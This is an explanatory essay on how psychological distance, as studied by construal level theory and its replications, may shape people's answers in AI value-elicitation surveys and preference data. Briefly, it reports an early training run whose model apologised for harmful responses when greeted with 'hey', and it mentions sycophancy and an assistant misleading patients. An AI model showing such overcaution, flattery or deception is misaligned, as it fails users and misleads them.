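# How psychological distance changes what people say they want from AI systems

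## The same question asked from near and from far

Value elicitation is the practice of asking people, by survey, rating, vote or discussion, what an AI system should do or prioritize. AI developers, governments and research groups all do it. Some of their questions are about AI in general or systems that nobody has built yet, while others are about a single reply from a chatbot that the respondent may be using at the time. These questions differ in psychological distance, which is how far something feels from oneself, here and now. Construal level theory, from social psychology, holds that people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones and choose differently as a result. If that is true of questions about AI, the answers that developers collect depend partly on how distant they make the subject feel.

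### How people's answers reach an AI system

General surveys have the loosest connection to any actual model. In November and December 2025, YouGov polled 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, 64% worried about AI taking jobs, and 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it. These figures may influence a legislature or a company's policy team, but an assistant can't use them to decide how to word its next reply. An earlier survey had a more direct link to a developer. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans wrote and ranked endings in June 2023 for a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public", and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,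 agreed to consider the results and respond to them.

Asking people to write principles for an AI system brings the question closer to the system itself. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public draft a constitution, a written list of principles that developers train a model to follow. About 1,000 Americans accepted an invitation to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those that drew consensus in both opinion groups identified by Polis, and merged similar ones. They then reworded statements of the form "The AI should not do X" to fit the form the training method requires, "Choose the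 response that is more X".

The research paper of the same name, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), treats all this as the first of two stages, with training as the second. For each prompt in a database, a grader model picks which of two replies better fits a principle. A preference model learns from these choices how to score replies, and the chatbot then learns to produce replies that score well. Anthropic found this harder than expected. Early versions answered the prompt "hey" by apologizing for their previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses, because the examples about harmlessness had overwhelmed those about helpfulness. The team fixed this by changing the weights, which the public had not voted on.

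A constitution can be written without a vote. Anthropic wrote the one it published for Claude in January 2026 itself, with feedback from outside reviewers. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, lists generating synthetic data and ranking responses among its uses.

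People can also pick the replies they like instead of working from principles. Developers train models on preference data, which are records of which of several replies people chose or how they rated them. OpenAI has also used such choices to revise its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four candidate replies to each prompt and explained their rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same sessions, participants then rated six written criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Afterwards, researchers looked for places where the rankings departed from the Model Spec and proposed changes. OpenAI concedes that the step from single conversations to a general rule is "not an exact science", and it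 did not take the finished proposals back to the participants.

A developer can therefore have two sets of answers about the same behaviour, one from people who voted on a principle and one from people who picked a reply. If the two conflict, the developer has to decide which to train on.

### From distance to abstraction, and from abstraction to choice

*Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) defines psychological distance as distance from the self, here and now. Things can be distant in time, in space, socially or in likelihood. An assistant that will exist in 2036 is distant in time, and one working in a foreign hospital is distant in space. Advice a chatbot gives to a stranger is more socially distant than advice it gives to you. A machine that may never exist is distant in likelihood.

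Construal level is how abstractly or concretely a person represents something. A high-level description of locking a door gives the purpose, "securing the house", and a low-level one gives the procedure, "putting a key in the lock". *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the celebration of a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003), which set out the theory for distance in time, offers a test for telling the two levels apart. Changing a high-level feature changes the meaning of the whole thing, while changing a low-level one hardly does. By this test, honesty is a high-level feature of an AI assistant and paragraph length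 is a low-level one, because an assistant that starts lying becomes a different sort of thing and one that starts using shorter paragraphs does not.

The theory has two steps, and the first is that distance makes people think more abstractly. Trope and Liberman explain this as a habit that people overextend. People usually know few details about far-off events and can postpone the practical decisions, so they get used to thinking about such events in outline. They keep doing so even when they have the same information about a near event and a far one. This is a stronger claim than that people know little about the future, and only a test that holds the information equal can support it.

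The second link is from abstraction to judgment. Someone who thinks abstractly gives more weight to values and to desirability, meaning how good an outcome is, and less to feasibility, meaning how easy the outcome is to reach. Trope and Liberman report an experiment in which students at Tel Aviv University chose between course assignments that were either easy, with readings in Hebrew, or hard, with readings in English, and whose topics were either interesting or dull. Students put ease ahead of interest when the assignment began at once, but interest ahead of ease when it began nine weeks later, although they would have one week to do the work in either case. The result links distance to choice, but the role of abstraction in that link remains an inference.

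A weighted average is a simple way to write the prediction down. Let H be how much a person likes an option for its purpose, L how much they like it for its practical and incidental features, and w the weight they put on purpose, somewhere between 0 and 1:

value = w × H + (1 − w) × L

Distance raises w but does not change H or L. An option therefore becomes more appealing with distance when H is larger than L, and less appealing when L is larger.

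### An assistant's candour

Suppose a pollster asks a woman how AI systems should behave in ten years, and she says they should tell people unwelcome truths. That evening she shows an assistant her business plan for a café. It drafts two replies, one that criticizes her rent estimate in detail and one that praises the idea and suggests a next step, and she prefers the one with praise.

Some invented numbers show how the theory would explain her switch. She rates the candid reply 8 for purpose and 2 for pleasantness and convenience, and the encouraging reply 3 and 9. When w, the weight on purpose, is 0.7, the candid reply scores higher, 6.2 to 4.8. When w is 0.4, the encouraging reply scores higher, 6.6 to 4.4. Her ratings stay the same and only the weight changes, so we don't need to suppose that she was posturing for the pollster or fooling herself in the evening.

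That people behave like this is a hypothesis to test. The closest precedent is *Abstract and concrete self-evaluative goals* (Freitas, Salovey and Liberman, 2001), which studied people's interest in feedback about themselves. Participants were less interested in negative feedback when it was close in time. Trope and Liberman sum up the pattern as a preference for informative but unflattering feedback in the distant future and for flattering but uninformative feedback in the near future. This supports the hypothesis because the feedback was about the participants themselves in both conditions, so a change in whose interests were at stake cannot explain the shift. But Freitas and colleagues traced the effect to an aversion to inconvenience. A frank reply on a screen takes no longer to read than a flattering one, though acting on it may well take the café's owner a weekend, so it is not clear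 that the result carries over to AI systems.

However, what the theory counts as high-level depends on the person's goal. In another experiment that Trope and Liberman describe, participants chose between a funny film that taught them little and an informative film that was not funny. Distance in time made the informative film more appealing when the goal was to learn, and the funny film more appealing when the goal was to get into a good mood. So if the woman goes to her assistant for encouragement rather than analysis, distance should make her want more encouragement.

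People close to a decision may not prefer comfort to criticism. Someone about to sign a lease has more reason than a survey respondent to want the flaws pointed out. Some users do want this. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 10.8% of the 80,508 Claude users interviewed raised sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree too readily, as a concern.

### How big is a difference?

Psychologists often report the difference between two groups as an effect size called d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. Suppose one group rates the importance of candour in an assistant of 2036 and averages 7 out of 10, while another rates it for an assistant tonight and averages 6. If the standard deviation is 2 points in each group, d is (7 − 6) ÷ 2, or 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, a random member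 of the first group would then give a higher rating than a random member of the second about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. A negative d means that the difference is in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

The scale matters especially for this theory. When Calderon and colleagues repeated an influential test of its first link, for distance in time, they found a d of 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. By the same arithmetic, those values correspond to about 52% and 74%.

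### Five differences at once

Even a large difference (d) between answers to the two candour questions would not show that distance caused it, because four other things also change between the pollster's call and the evening with the business plan.

| What changes | The pollster's question | The evening's question |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Ten years away | Tonight |
| The system she pictures | An imagined machine, perhaps far more capable than today's | A product she knows |
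| Generality | A rule for how AI should behave | A verdict on one reply |
| Personal stake | Hers only as one member of the public | Her own plan, money and pride |
| Experience of use | Possibly none | She is using the assistant as she answers |

Some of these factors are easy to confuse with distance. A respondent's stake is what she stands to gain or lose, while social distance is how close she is to the other person, so her brother's business plan is socially near even if she has no money in it. People may judge an unlikely machine differently simply because they imagine it to be cleverer, rather than because its unlikelihood makes it distant. The generality of a question is also separate from construal level, which describes how the respondent thinks about it.

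Actual exercises mix the five. The Polis participants voted on general rules, but for a chatbot that a company was about to train. OpenAI's participants judged particular replies, but to prompts from a hypothetical user, so none of their own plans were at stake. Anthropic's interviewees already used an AI product, but Anthropic asked them a question far removed from using a product: "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?"

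The effect of experience is also hard to isolate, because people who use AI differ in other ways from those who don't. In the YouGov survey, 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. Using AI may have made people less worried, but the heaviest users were also disproportionately young, male and college-educated, and Anthropic suspects that their lower worry reflects the outlook of early adopters.

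If each of the five can take two values, the candour question has 32 possible versions. Comparing the pollster's version with the evening's covers only two of them, and those two differ in all five ways. To find out what time alone does, a researcher would have to change only the date and keep the system, the wording, the plan and the respondent's experience the same. The two links of the theory need separate tests for a similar reason. A question about general principles may lead people to think abstractly with no distance involved, so abstract thinking could shape what they say about AI even if distance did not make them think abstractly.

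## Does distance make people think more abstractly?

To test the first link of the theory, researchers have to measure how abstractly someone is thinking. The most widely used measure is the Behavior Identification Form, which Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989 to study lasting differences between people. The form lists 25 everyday activities, each with one description of how a person does it and another of why, and respondents choose the description they prefer. The earlier example of locking a door comes from this form, and another item describes resisting temptation as either "saying 'no'" or "showing moral courage". A respondent's score is the number of "why" descriptions they choose.

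The word "by" helps distinguish abstract descriptions of an action from concrete ones. *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal* (Liberman, Sagristano and Trope, 2002) uses the example of reading a science fiction book. A reader can broaden her horizons by reading the book, but she can't read the book by broadening her horizons, so "broadening my horizons" is the more abstract description. Similarly, an AI assistant can protect a café owner's savings by criticizing her rent estimate, but not the reverse, so "protecting her savings" is the more abstract description.

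Abstract descriptions also leave things out. Liberman and colleagues point out that waving a hand can be a greeting or a threat. Anyone who calls it "showing friendliness" has chosen one reading and dropped the details that don't fit, such as how fast the hand moved. People who describe an assistant's behaviour have to make the same kind of choice. If an assistant declines to name a drug dose, one person may call that protecting the user and another may call it condescending.

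### Small studies with large effects

In Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiment, 32 participants imagined doing 19 of the form's activities, some tomorrow and the others next year. The next-year group chose more "why" descriptions, and Calderon and colleagues calculate an effect size of d = 0.92 from the published statistics. The small sample makes this estimate imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.18 to 1.66.

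Fujita and colleagues tested spatial distance in 2006. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine a new apartment that was just under 3 miles away or over 3,000 miles away, outside Los Angeles. The students then chose descriptions for 13 things they might do there. Those who imagined the distant apartment chose more "why" descriptions (d = 0.55, interval 0.06 to 1.03).

A sorting task gave a similar result. Liberman and colleagues gave 84 students lists of 38 objects for each of four events, including a camping trip and a yard sale, and asked them to sort each list into groups. Students who imagined the events as near made 7.06 groups on average, while those who imagined them as distant made 5.90, so the distant group's categories were broader. The difference is a d of about 0.84 if the two conditions had equal numbers of students. But the distant wording was also vaguer. For example,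 the near yard sale was "this upcoming weekend" and the distant one was "sometime next summer". Vague wording might lead people to make fewer groups whatever the date.

In *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction*, Soderberg, Callahan, Kochersberger and colleagues (2015) combined 310 effect sizes from 125 studies and estimated that distance in time had an effect on abstraction of about d = 0.50.

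An average of published studies can overstate the true effect if journals mostly publish studies that found the predicted effect. The median experiment on distance and abstract thinking had 70 participants. With 35 people in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant by the usual test only if the observed d (the difference in standard deviations) is at least about 0.48. Suppose the true effect were 0.08 and journals published only significant results in the predicted direction. Every published d from studies of this size would then be at least about 0.48, and the average would be higher. A published average of 0.50 is therefore not enough to establish whether the true effect is 0.50 or much smaller.

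Soderberg and colleagues found some evidence of this publication bias in their data. Correcting for it is difficult because the corrected estimate depends on what one assumes about the missing studies. In a 2024 preprint, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a newer method. Calderon and colleagues report that the corrected effect of distance on abstraction was near zero, and that the literature contained far more positive results than studies of that size should produce. However, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a Replication Index blog post about the method in general, argues that the method can pull real effects towards zero, partly because it averages across models that include one with no effect. Reanalysing the old studies was unlikely to settle the matter, so researchers needed new data from larger samples, with the analysis fixed in advance.

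### A larger test of time

Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood ran one such study, *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* They began by listing earlier experiments that varied distance and used the form. Experiments with 26, 32 and 34 participants produced effects between 0.68 and 0.88, on a scale almost identical to d. One with 150 participants produced 0.34. The largest, an unpublished 2009 study by Bar-Anan with 897 participants, produced −0.18, meaning that people who imagined the distant future chose fewer "why" descriptions. If there were publication bias, we would expect effects to shrink like this as samples grew.

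For their own experiment, they recruited 520 students at the University of California, Davis, and kept 485 after applying preregistered exclusion rules. To make the distance vivid, they had each student think about everything that would happen to them one day or one year from then, select the exact date, and spend a full minute imagining what life would be like. Out of 25 "why" descriptions, the one-year group then chose 13.88 on average and the one-day group chose 12.60, a difference of d = 0.276 (interval 0.097 to 0.455). With a difference of that size, a random student from the one-year group would score higher than one from the one-day group about 58% of the time.

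This is decent evidence that distance in time can make people think somewhat more abstractly, but the effect is less than a third the size Liberman and Trope found. Ledgerwood worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, but she and her co-authors now think it probably overestimated the effect.

### Four kinds of distance in 78 laboratories

Calderon and colleagues' replication, published in April 2026, covered all four kinds of distance. When they looked for experiments to repeat, they found that few had directly tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly. In a bibliography of 844 articles on the theory, only six had a relevant experiment that the 2015 meta-analysis had not already included. Much of the research tests how distance affects judgments and choices, and assumes the change in abstraction.

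Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable answers from 11,775 people, in 15 languages. The participants' mean age was 21.6, and 69% were women. Software randomly assigned each person to one kind of distance, and then to its near or far version.

The experiment on time repeated the one from 1998, and the experiment on space repeated the one from 2006 with local cities. Participants in Gothenburg, for example, imagined a new home either less than 5 km away or outside Kiruna, more than 1,200 km away. The team found no suitable earlier experiments for the other two kinds of distance, so they designed their own. For social distance, participants imagined someone else doing the activities. A 24-year-old British woman might have imagined Hannah, who was 26, had a similar education and shared several of her interests, or Paul, who was 44 and had little in common with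 her. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend who would move only if he got a new job, and the friend put his chances of getting it at either 95% or 5%.

| Kind of distance | Near and far versions | "Why" choices, near | "Why" choices, far | Effect on abstraction, d (95% interval) | Effect on felt distance, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow, next year | 9.09 of 19 | 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.98 |
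| Space | Own city, distant city | 8.31 of 13 | 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 1.22 |
| Social | Similar person, dissimilar person | 10.60 of 25 | 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 (−0.35 to −0.19) | 1.58 |
| Likelihood | 95% chance, 5% chance | 4.53 of 9 | 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 1.98 |

Distance in time had an effect in the predicted direction, but it was only 9% as large as the original effect. People who imagined next year chose, on average, 0.32 more "why" descriptions out of 19. Distance clearly increased the share of "why" descriptions for five of the 19 activities and clearly reduced it for another five, so the results don't look like a general shift towards abstract thinking.

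The effects of space and likelihood were too small to distinguish from zero. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, since people chose "why" descriptions more often for someone like Hannah than for someone like Paul.

The last column comes from a separate check at the end of the survey, where participants rated how distant the near or far version from one of the other experiments felt, on a scale from 1 to 7. The near and far ratings differed by a large amount, so people did feel that next year was farther off than tomorrow and that Paul was more remote than Hannah. Laboratories with wider gaps in these ratings did not find larger effects on abstraction.

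### Why Hannah got the better descriptions

A reviewer had noticed a problem with the form before the data came in. The "why" descriptions tend to sound nicer. For example, "showing moral courage" is more flattering than "saying 'no'." When Calderon and colleagues asked 302 people online to compare the two descriptions of each activity, the respondents rated the abstract ones as more positive (d = 0.75). Participants in the main study seem to have picked the more positive description for the person who resembled them, and that was usually the abstract one.

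The team then estimated how people would have chosen if both descriptions had been equally positive. The effect of social distance went from −0.27 to practically zero (0.006). The effect of time rose slightly, from 0.08 to 0.12. For space and likelihood, a simpler adjustment for positivity left both effects at about 0.03.

Abstraction may itself create a more favourable impression, so it is debatable whether positivity is only a confound here. Liberman and colleagues (2002) expect distance to move people from descriptions like "dialing a friend's number", which seems fairly neutral, to ones like "expressing friendliness", which seems quite positive. But even then the theory predicts nicer descriptions for Paul than for Hannah, and participants described Hannah more nicely.

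People who write surveys about AI can make the same mistake. "The assistant should respect the user's autonomy" sounds better than "the assistant should answer the question about fasting". If more people choose the first, they may be choosing it because it sounds better.

### What a shift of this size does to answers

For example, with the ratings the invented café owner gave, the candid and encouraging replies tie when w, her weight on purpose, is about 0.58. She prefers the candid reply if w is higher than that and the encouraging one if it is lower.

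Now suppose that many people face this choice, that their weights follow a bell curve, and that distance moves the weights as much as it moves scores on the form. Suppose also that the tipping point lies exactly halfway between the averages of the near and far groups, where a shift changes the most minds. The share of people who choose the candid reply would then rise by:

- 35 percentage points if d is 0.92, as in the 1998 experiment
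- 11 points if d is 0.276, as in the experiment by Sánchez and colleagues
- 3 points if d is 0.08, as in the multi-lab replication

So if a developer found that 70% of people wanted candour from the assistants of 2036 but only 50% chose the candid reply tonight, the date's effect on abstraction would probably explain little of the gap. Most would have to come from something else, such as the system people pictured or what they had at stake. Distance could also affect answers without making people think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues raise this possibility because they find it hard to see how such small effects on abstraction could produce the large effects on judgment and behaviour that earlier studies reported.

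*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) also reports evidence against the theory, from an attempt to repeat 20 published studies chosen at random from its literature. The samples were 2.5 times as large as the originals, with 6,513 people in total, and 19 of the 20 studies failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, or a d of about 0.2. The audit covered the theory in general, not just the link from distance to abstraction, but it makes the multi-lab result harder to treat as a fluke. The paper concludes only that if the reported effects exist, the original studies were too small to detect them.

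### The case for the defence

Defenders of the theory replied to Calderon and colleagues in the same journal with a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* (2026). They cite other evidence for the effect, including recent preregistered studies with large samples. They also argue that the effect is to be expected, because high-level features change less with distance and it would make sense for people to plan around what is likely to stay the same. For example, a house will still need securing next year, but its door may have a keypad instead of a key.

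They blame the failure on how the laboratories ran the replication. They say that many participants were inattentive, that some were not native speakers of the language they answered in, and that translations lost the intended meaning. They also say that the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with positivity, and that the checks did not test the manipulations participants had received.

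Inattention was a problem. When asked what they had been told to imagine, 17% of participants chose the wrong answer, and in the experiment on time 21.5% did. Leaving these people out makes little difference. The effect of time stays at 0.08, although its interval now just includes zero. One multiple-choice question won't catch everyone who was inattentive, so some inattentive people surely remained in the data. But if inattentive people show no effect and everyone else shows the original effect of 0.92, more than nine in ten participants would have to be inattentive to shrink the effect to 0.08.

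The complaint about translation is harder to judge. Each laboratory that used a language other than English had someone independently translate the materials back to check them, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effects varied with country or language. If poor translations were hiding a large effect, the laboratories that used English should have found it. These comparisons don't address the problem of participants who answered in a second language, since they could have been in any laboratory.

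The objection to the checks is a good one. The people who rated the distances had been in a different experiment, and those who rated time judged "something taking place tomorrow" or next year, without any of the activities. Calderon and colleagues designed it this way so that the ratings would not depend on memory or on participants' earlier answers. The ratings show that people find next year more distant than tomorrow when asked, but not that participants kept next year in mind while they answered 19 questions about locks and laundry.

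Perhaps they didn't, which might explain why Sánchez and colleagues found a larger effect. Their students had to pick a date and think about it for a minute. The weaker manipulation is more relevant to surveys, though, because a pollster who asks what AI should do "in ten years" does not usually make people picture the year. If a passing mention of the future hardly affects abstraction in an experiment, it probably hardly affects it in a poll either.

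The defenders also reanalysed some of the replication data and ran a new study, and in both they found an effect of distance in time. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the size of this effect. Effects between about 0.10 and 0.16 fit the intervals of both Calderon and colleagues and Sánchez and colleagues. Calderon and colleagues also estimate that the true effect in a new laboratory would fall between −0.13 and 0.29, and 0.276 is just inside that range. Distance in time probably makes people think slightly more abstractly, and perhaps more so if they stop to imagine it. The case for the other three kinds of distance is weaker, because the reanalysis and the new study both concern time.

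A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also questions the replication's design and measures. It mainly argues that psychologists should revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures. That is sensible advice, but someone writing a survey still needs a working estimate, and 0.92 or even 0.50 now looks far too high.

### Telling people to think abstractly

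An insensitive measure could also explain the weak results. The form measures only whether people think in terms of why or how, but the theory also includes other kinds of abstraction, such as using broad categories. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite 2023 research in which a modified form seemed to detect larger and more reliable effects of time.

The Behavior Identification Form can, however, detect when people's thinking becomes more abstract. To prepare for the replication, Mac Giolla and colleagues tested five measures of abstraction on a computer. Instead of varying distance, they directly asked participants to imagine events in more abstract or more concrete terms. Only the form worked as intended, with a d of 1.42, which means that a random person from the abstract group would outscore a random person from the concrete group about 84% of the time.

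Some of that 1.42 effect may come from participants trying to comply, since people just told to think abstractly can probably guess which descriptions the researcher hopes they will choose. Ordinary survey questions contain no such instruction, so their wording probably has a smaller effect.

The wording of a question can still affect answers, even if distance has only a weak effect. Suppose a pollster asks half her respondents about assistants in 2036 and the other half about assistants today, in otherwise identical questions. Going by the replication, the date will barely change how abstractly they think. If she instead asks everyone about today's assistants, but asks half why an assistant should tell people unwelcome truths and half how it should tell a café owner that her rent estimate is too low, she steers the first group towards purposes and the second towards details, with no difference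 in distance. If that moved people's weights by even half of 1.42, the share choosing candour in the café example could shift by up to 28 percentage points.

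## Does distance change which values people apply?

Most experiments on the theory's second link, from abstract thinking to judgment, vary distance without measuring how abstractly people think, so they are weak tests of the theory. They can still help a developer, who mainly needs to know whether people answer a question about assistants in 2036 differently from one about assistants today. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether abstraction causes the difference.

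### Values and plans

In 2009, Eyal and colleagues measured how well people's values predict their plans. Participants rated 56 values, such as loyalty and ambition, as guiding principles in their lives. They also rated how likely they were, either next week or next year, to do 30 things that express such values, such as using environmentally friendly products. Ledgerwood, Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Flexibility and Consistency in Evaluative Responding*, report that the average correlation between values and matching intentions was higher for next year (0.40) than for next week (0.25). If the scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for a value would also be in the top half for the matching intentions about 63% of the time for next year and 58% of the time for next week.

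That gap is modest, and part of it may have nothing to do with abstraction. People already know a lot about their next week. For example, someone who cares about the environment but has just filled her cupboards will rate a purchase next week as unlikely and one next year as likely, however abstractly she thinks. People also have more chances to act on a value in a year than in a week.

A follow-up experiment kept the activity the same and compared the effects of desirability and feasibility. Participants said how much time they would give to help a graduate student with her dissertation experiments, which took place either early in the morning or in the afternoon. When the sessions were a few days away, the time of day predicted how much help people offered, but how much they valued benevolence did not. When the sessions were a few months away, the reverse was true. If the same holds for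 AI, people choosing an assistant for next week should care more about how easy it is to set up, while people describing an assistant for the distant future should care more about whether it fits their values.

Distance may also protect people's answers from passing influences. Ledgerwood and colleagues told participants they would discuss a proposal to make everyone an organ donor unless they opted out. On a background form, the supposed discussion partner had added a remark for or against the idea. The remark moved participants' private attitudes towards the partner's when the policy was to start in a week, but not when it was to start in a year.

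In another experiment, the team used an exercise, rather than a change of date, to make people think abstractly or concretely. Participants had rated their support for the existing American system weeks earlier, and after the exercise they said how they would vote on universal healthcare. The standardized coefficients below show how many standard deviations voting intentions change when a predictor changes by one standard deviation. The coefficients for ideology are negative because people who liked the existing system opposed the reform.

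| Exercise | Partner's opinion | Own ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Abstract | −0.07 | −0.42 |

These experiments deal with two of the usual confounds. A national policy applies to the same people whether it starts next week or next year, so changing the date does not change the respondent's stake. Making an issue more personally relevant also led participants to list more thoughts and spend longer on it, while changing the date did not. In a similar experiment on deporting illegal immigrants, ideology predicted participants' answers better when the policy was distant, whereas it should have predicted them less well if people simply cared less about distant policies. The main reason for caution is that the experiments are old and belong to the literature from which a later audit could reproduce only one study in 20. Two of the chapter's three authors also founded the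 theory.

If the results hold, distance brings out whichever value a person already cares about most, rather than pushing everyone towards the same values. Eyal and colleagues had participants imagine choosing between working extra hours to improve their chances of promotion and helping a friend. People who put achievement well above benevolence found achievement more relevant to the choice when it was a year away, and people with the opposite priorities found benevolence more relevant. *Manipulating the odds*, a paper on cheating, describes a similar pattern in research by Rixom and Mishra, in which abstract thinking made people more honest in general but less honest when a lie would raise money for charity.

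A pollster who compares only average answers could miss this effect. Suppose half her respondents value honesty most and half value kindness most. If she asked about a distant date, the first group would want more candour from an assistant and the second would want less, so the average might not change. The effect would then appear only in the correlation between people's values and their answers.

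### Wrongness at a distance

Researchers have tested the second link most thoroughly on moral judgment. In 2008, Eyal and colleagues gave Israeli participants stories about people who break a moral rule in circumstances that make the act harmless. In these stories, a woman cuts up an old flag for cleaning rags, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a brother and sister have sex once, with contraception, and keep it secret. If distance makes people weigh the rule more and the circumstances less, they should judge the same acts more harshly from further away. Participants did so when they imagined the acts happening next year instead of tomorrow, and when they took another person's point of view instead of their own. They also gave more credit for good deeds with a mixed motive when the deeds were a year away.

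Gong and Medin found the opposite. In their 2012 experiment, 34 Americans first answered a chain of questions about either why or how they should look after their health. The "how" questions, which were meant to encourage concrete thinking, led to harsher judgments. When Gong and Medin repeated Eyal and colleagues' experiment on time, 36 Americans judged transgressions set tomorrow more harshly than those set further in the future.

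Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, repeated four of these experiments with students in Belgrade to try to settle the matter. Both original teams supplied their materials and data. The researchers preregistered a plan to use samples large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting effects as big as the original ones. The table gives the results as g, a version of d with a small correction for sample size. A negative number means the difference was in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

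| What varied | What students judged | Belgrade students | Effect in Belgrade, g | Effect with earlier data added, g (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow or next year | Wrongness of transgressions | 116 | −0.06 | −0.07 (210) |
| Own or another person's view | Wrongness of transgressions | 105 | 0.62 | 0.62 (145) |
| Tomorrow or next year | Virtue of good deeds | 84 | −0.26 | 0.06 (131) |
| "Why" or "how" questions | Wrongness of transgressions | 48 | −0.68 | −0.34 (163) |

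Only the effects of viewpoint and of the "why" and "how" questions were clearly different from zero. For time and transgressions, the 95% interval for the combined data runs from −0.32 to 0.19, so an effect larger than about 0.2 in the predicted direction is unlikely, though a smaller one could easily have gone undetected. The average also combines conflicting results, since the Israeli data supported the theory, the American data contradicted it and the Serbian data showed no clear effect.

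The effect of viewpoint is large, and the theory predicted it, but it has a simpler explanation. People in the distant condition thought of someone they knew, such as a neighbour or a relative, and judged the acts as that person would. If students believe their relatives are stricter than they are about flags and incest, they will give harsher ratings without thinking more abstractly. Surveys about AI have the same ambiguity. Respondents may give a more principled answer to "What would most people want an assistant to do?" than to "What would you want?" because they are guessing at other people's opinions.

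The result for "why" and "how" questions is awkward for the theory, because those questions are among its standard ways of changing how abstractly people think. Three groups in three countries have now found that "how" questions lead to harsher judgments, although the Israeli results were weaker. Gong and Medin therefore concluded in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)* that the effect is fairly robust. In an accompanying comment, Eyal, Liberman and Trope suggested that asking why someone broke a rule brings excuses to mind. A person who asks why the siblings did it may think "because they loved each other" rather than "because they were sinful". They tested this on 83 students. Those who considered why the characters acted reported thinking more about the circumstances than those who considered how. They also judged the acts somewhat less harshly, but that difference fell just short of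 statistical significance.

That explanation seems plausible for questions about the act itself. It fits the earlier experiments less well, because their "why" questions were about the participants' own health, which offers no excuses for incest. Žeželj and Jokić made a similar point in their reply. They also tested the idea on good deeds with 107 students. Those who considered why someone did the deed rated it less virtuous than those who considered how (4.47 against 4.87 out of 7), but again the difference was not quite significant.

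So the word "why" in a question about AI does not reliably turn people's attention to values. "Why should an assistant tell people unwelcome truths?" calls for a purpose, while "Why did the assistant hide the bad news?" calls for a cause, and respondents may come up with reasons to forgive it.

*Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports that people in Seoul and Los Angeles judged harmful acts less wrong when they took place far away or at another time, or when local authorities approved of them. The researchers had predicted this on evolutionary grounds, because people benefit from condemning wrongdoers mostly within their own social circle. An earlier study, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, tested the same prediction, counting only judgments of acts that participants had already called bad. These acts were plain harms rather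 than victimless taboo violations, which may partly explain why the results differ from those of Eyal and colleagues. If the finding carries over to AI, people might object less to an assistant that misleads patients in a foreign hospital than to one that misleads patients in their own, for reasons that have little to do with abstraction.

Distance can also change what a judgment depends on without changing its average. In *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, participants judged how responsible a man called Alex was for what he had done. Those near to him and those far from him were about equally harsh overall, but the far group gave more weight to distal intent, meaning his overall aim rather than the intention behind the immediate act. When he had such an aim, ratings rose from 3.87 to 5.70 in the far group and from 4.19 to 5.02 in the near group. Like the findings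 on values and plans, this suggests that comparing average answers from near and far groups could miss the effect that matters.

A study of snap impressions also supports the theory. In *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed Chinese students a sentence and then asked whether a word such as "unfair" had appeared in it. When a sentence implies unfairness without using the word, people take longer to say no. The delay averaged 124 milliseconds when students believed the events had happened 5,000 km away and 40 milliseconds when they believed the distance was 5 km. The effect is large (d = 0.71), but it comes from 68 people, and effects on abstraction found in samples of that size have mostly shrunk in larger replications.

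### Policies that start later and advice to other people

Sometimes what people want to do conflicts with what they think they should do. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, define these options by when their benefits arrive. A "want" option is more enjoyable than a "should" option at the moment of choice, but brings less benefit in total afterwards, even after ordinary discounting of the future. By this definition, the encouraging reply to the café owner is a "want" and the candid reply is a "should" if the criticism eventually does her more good than the praise.

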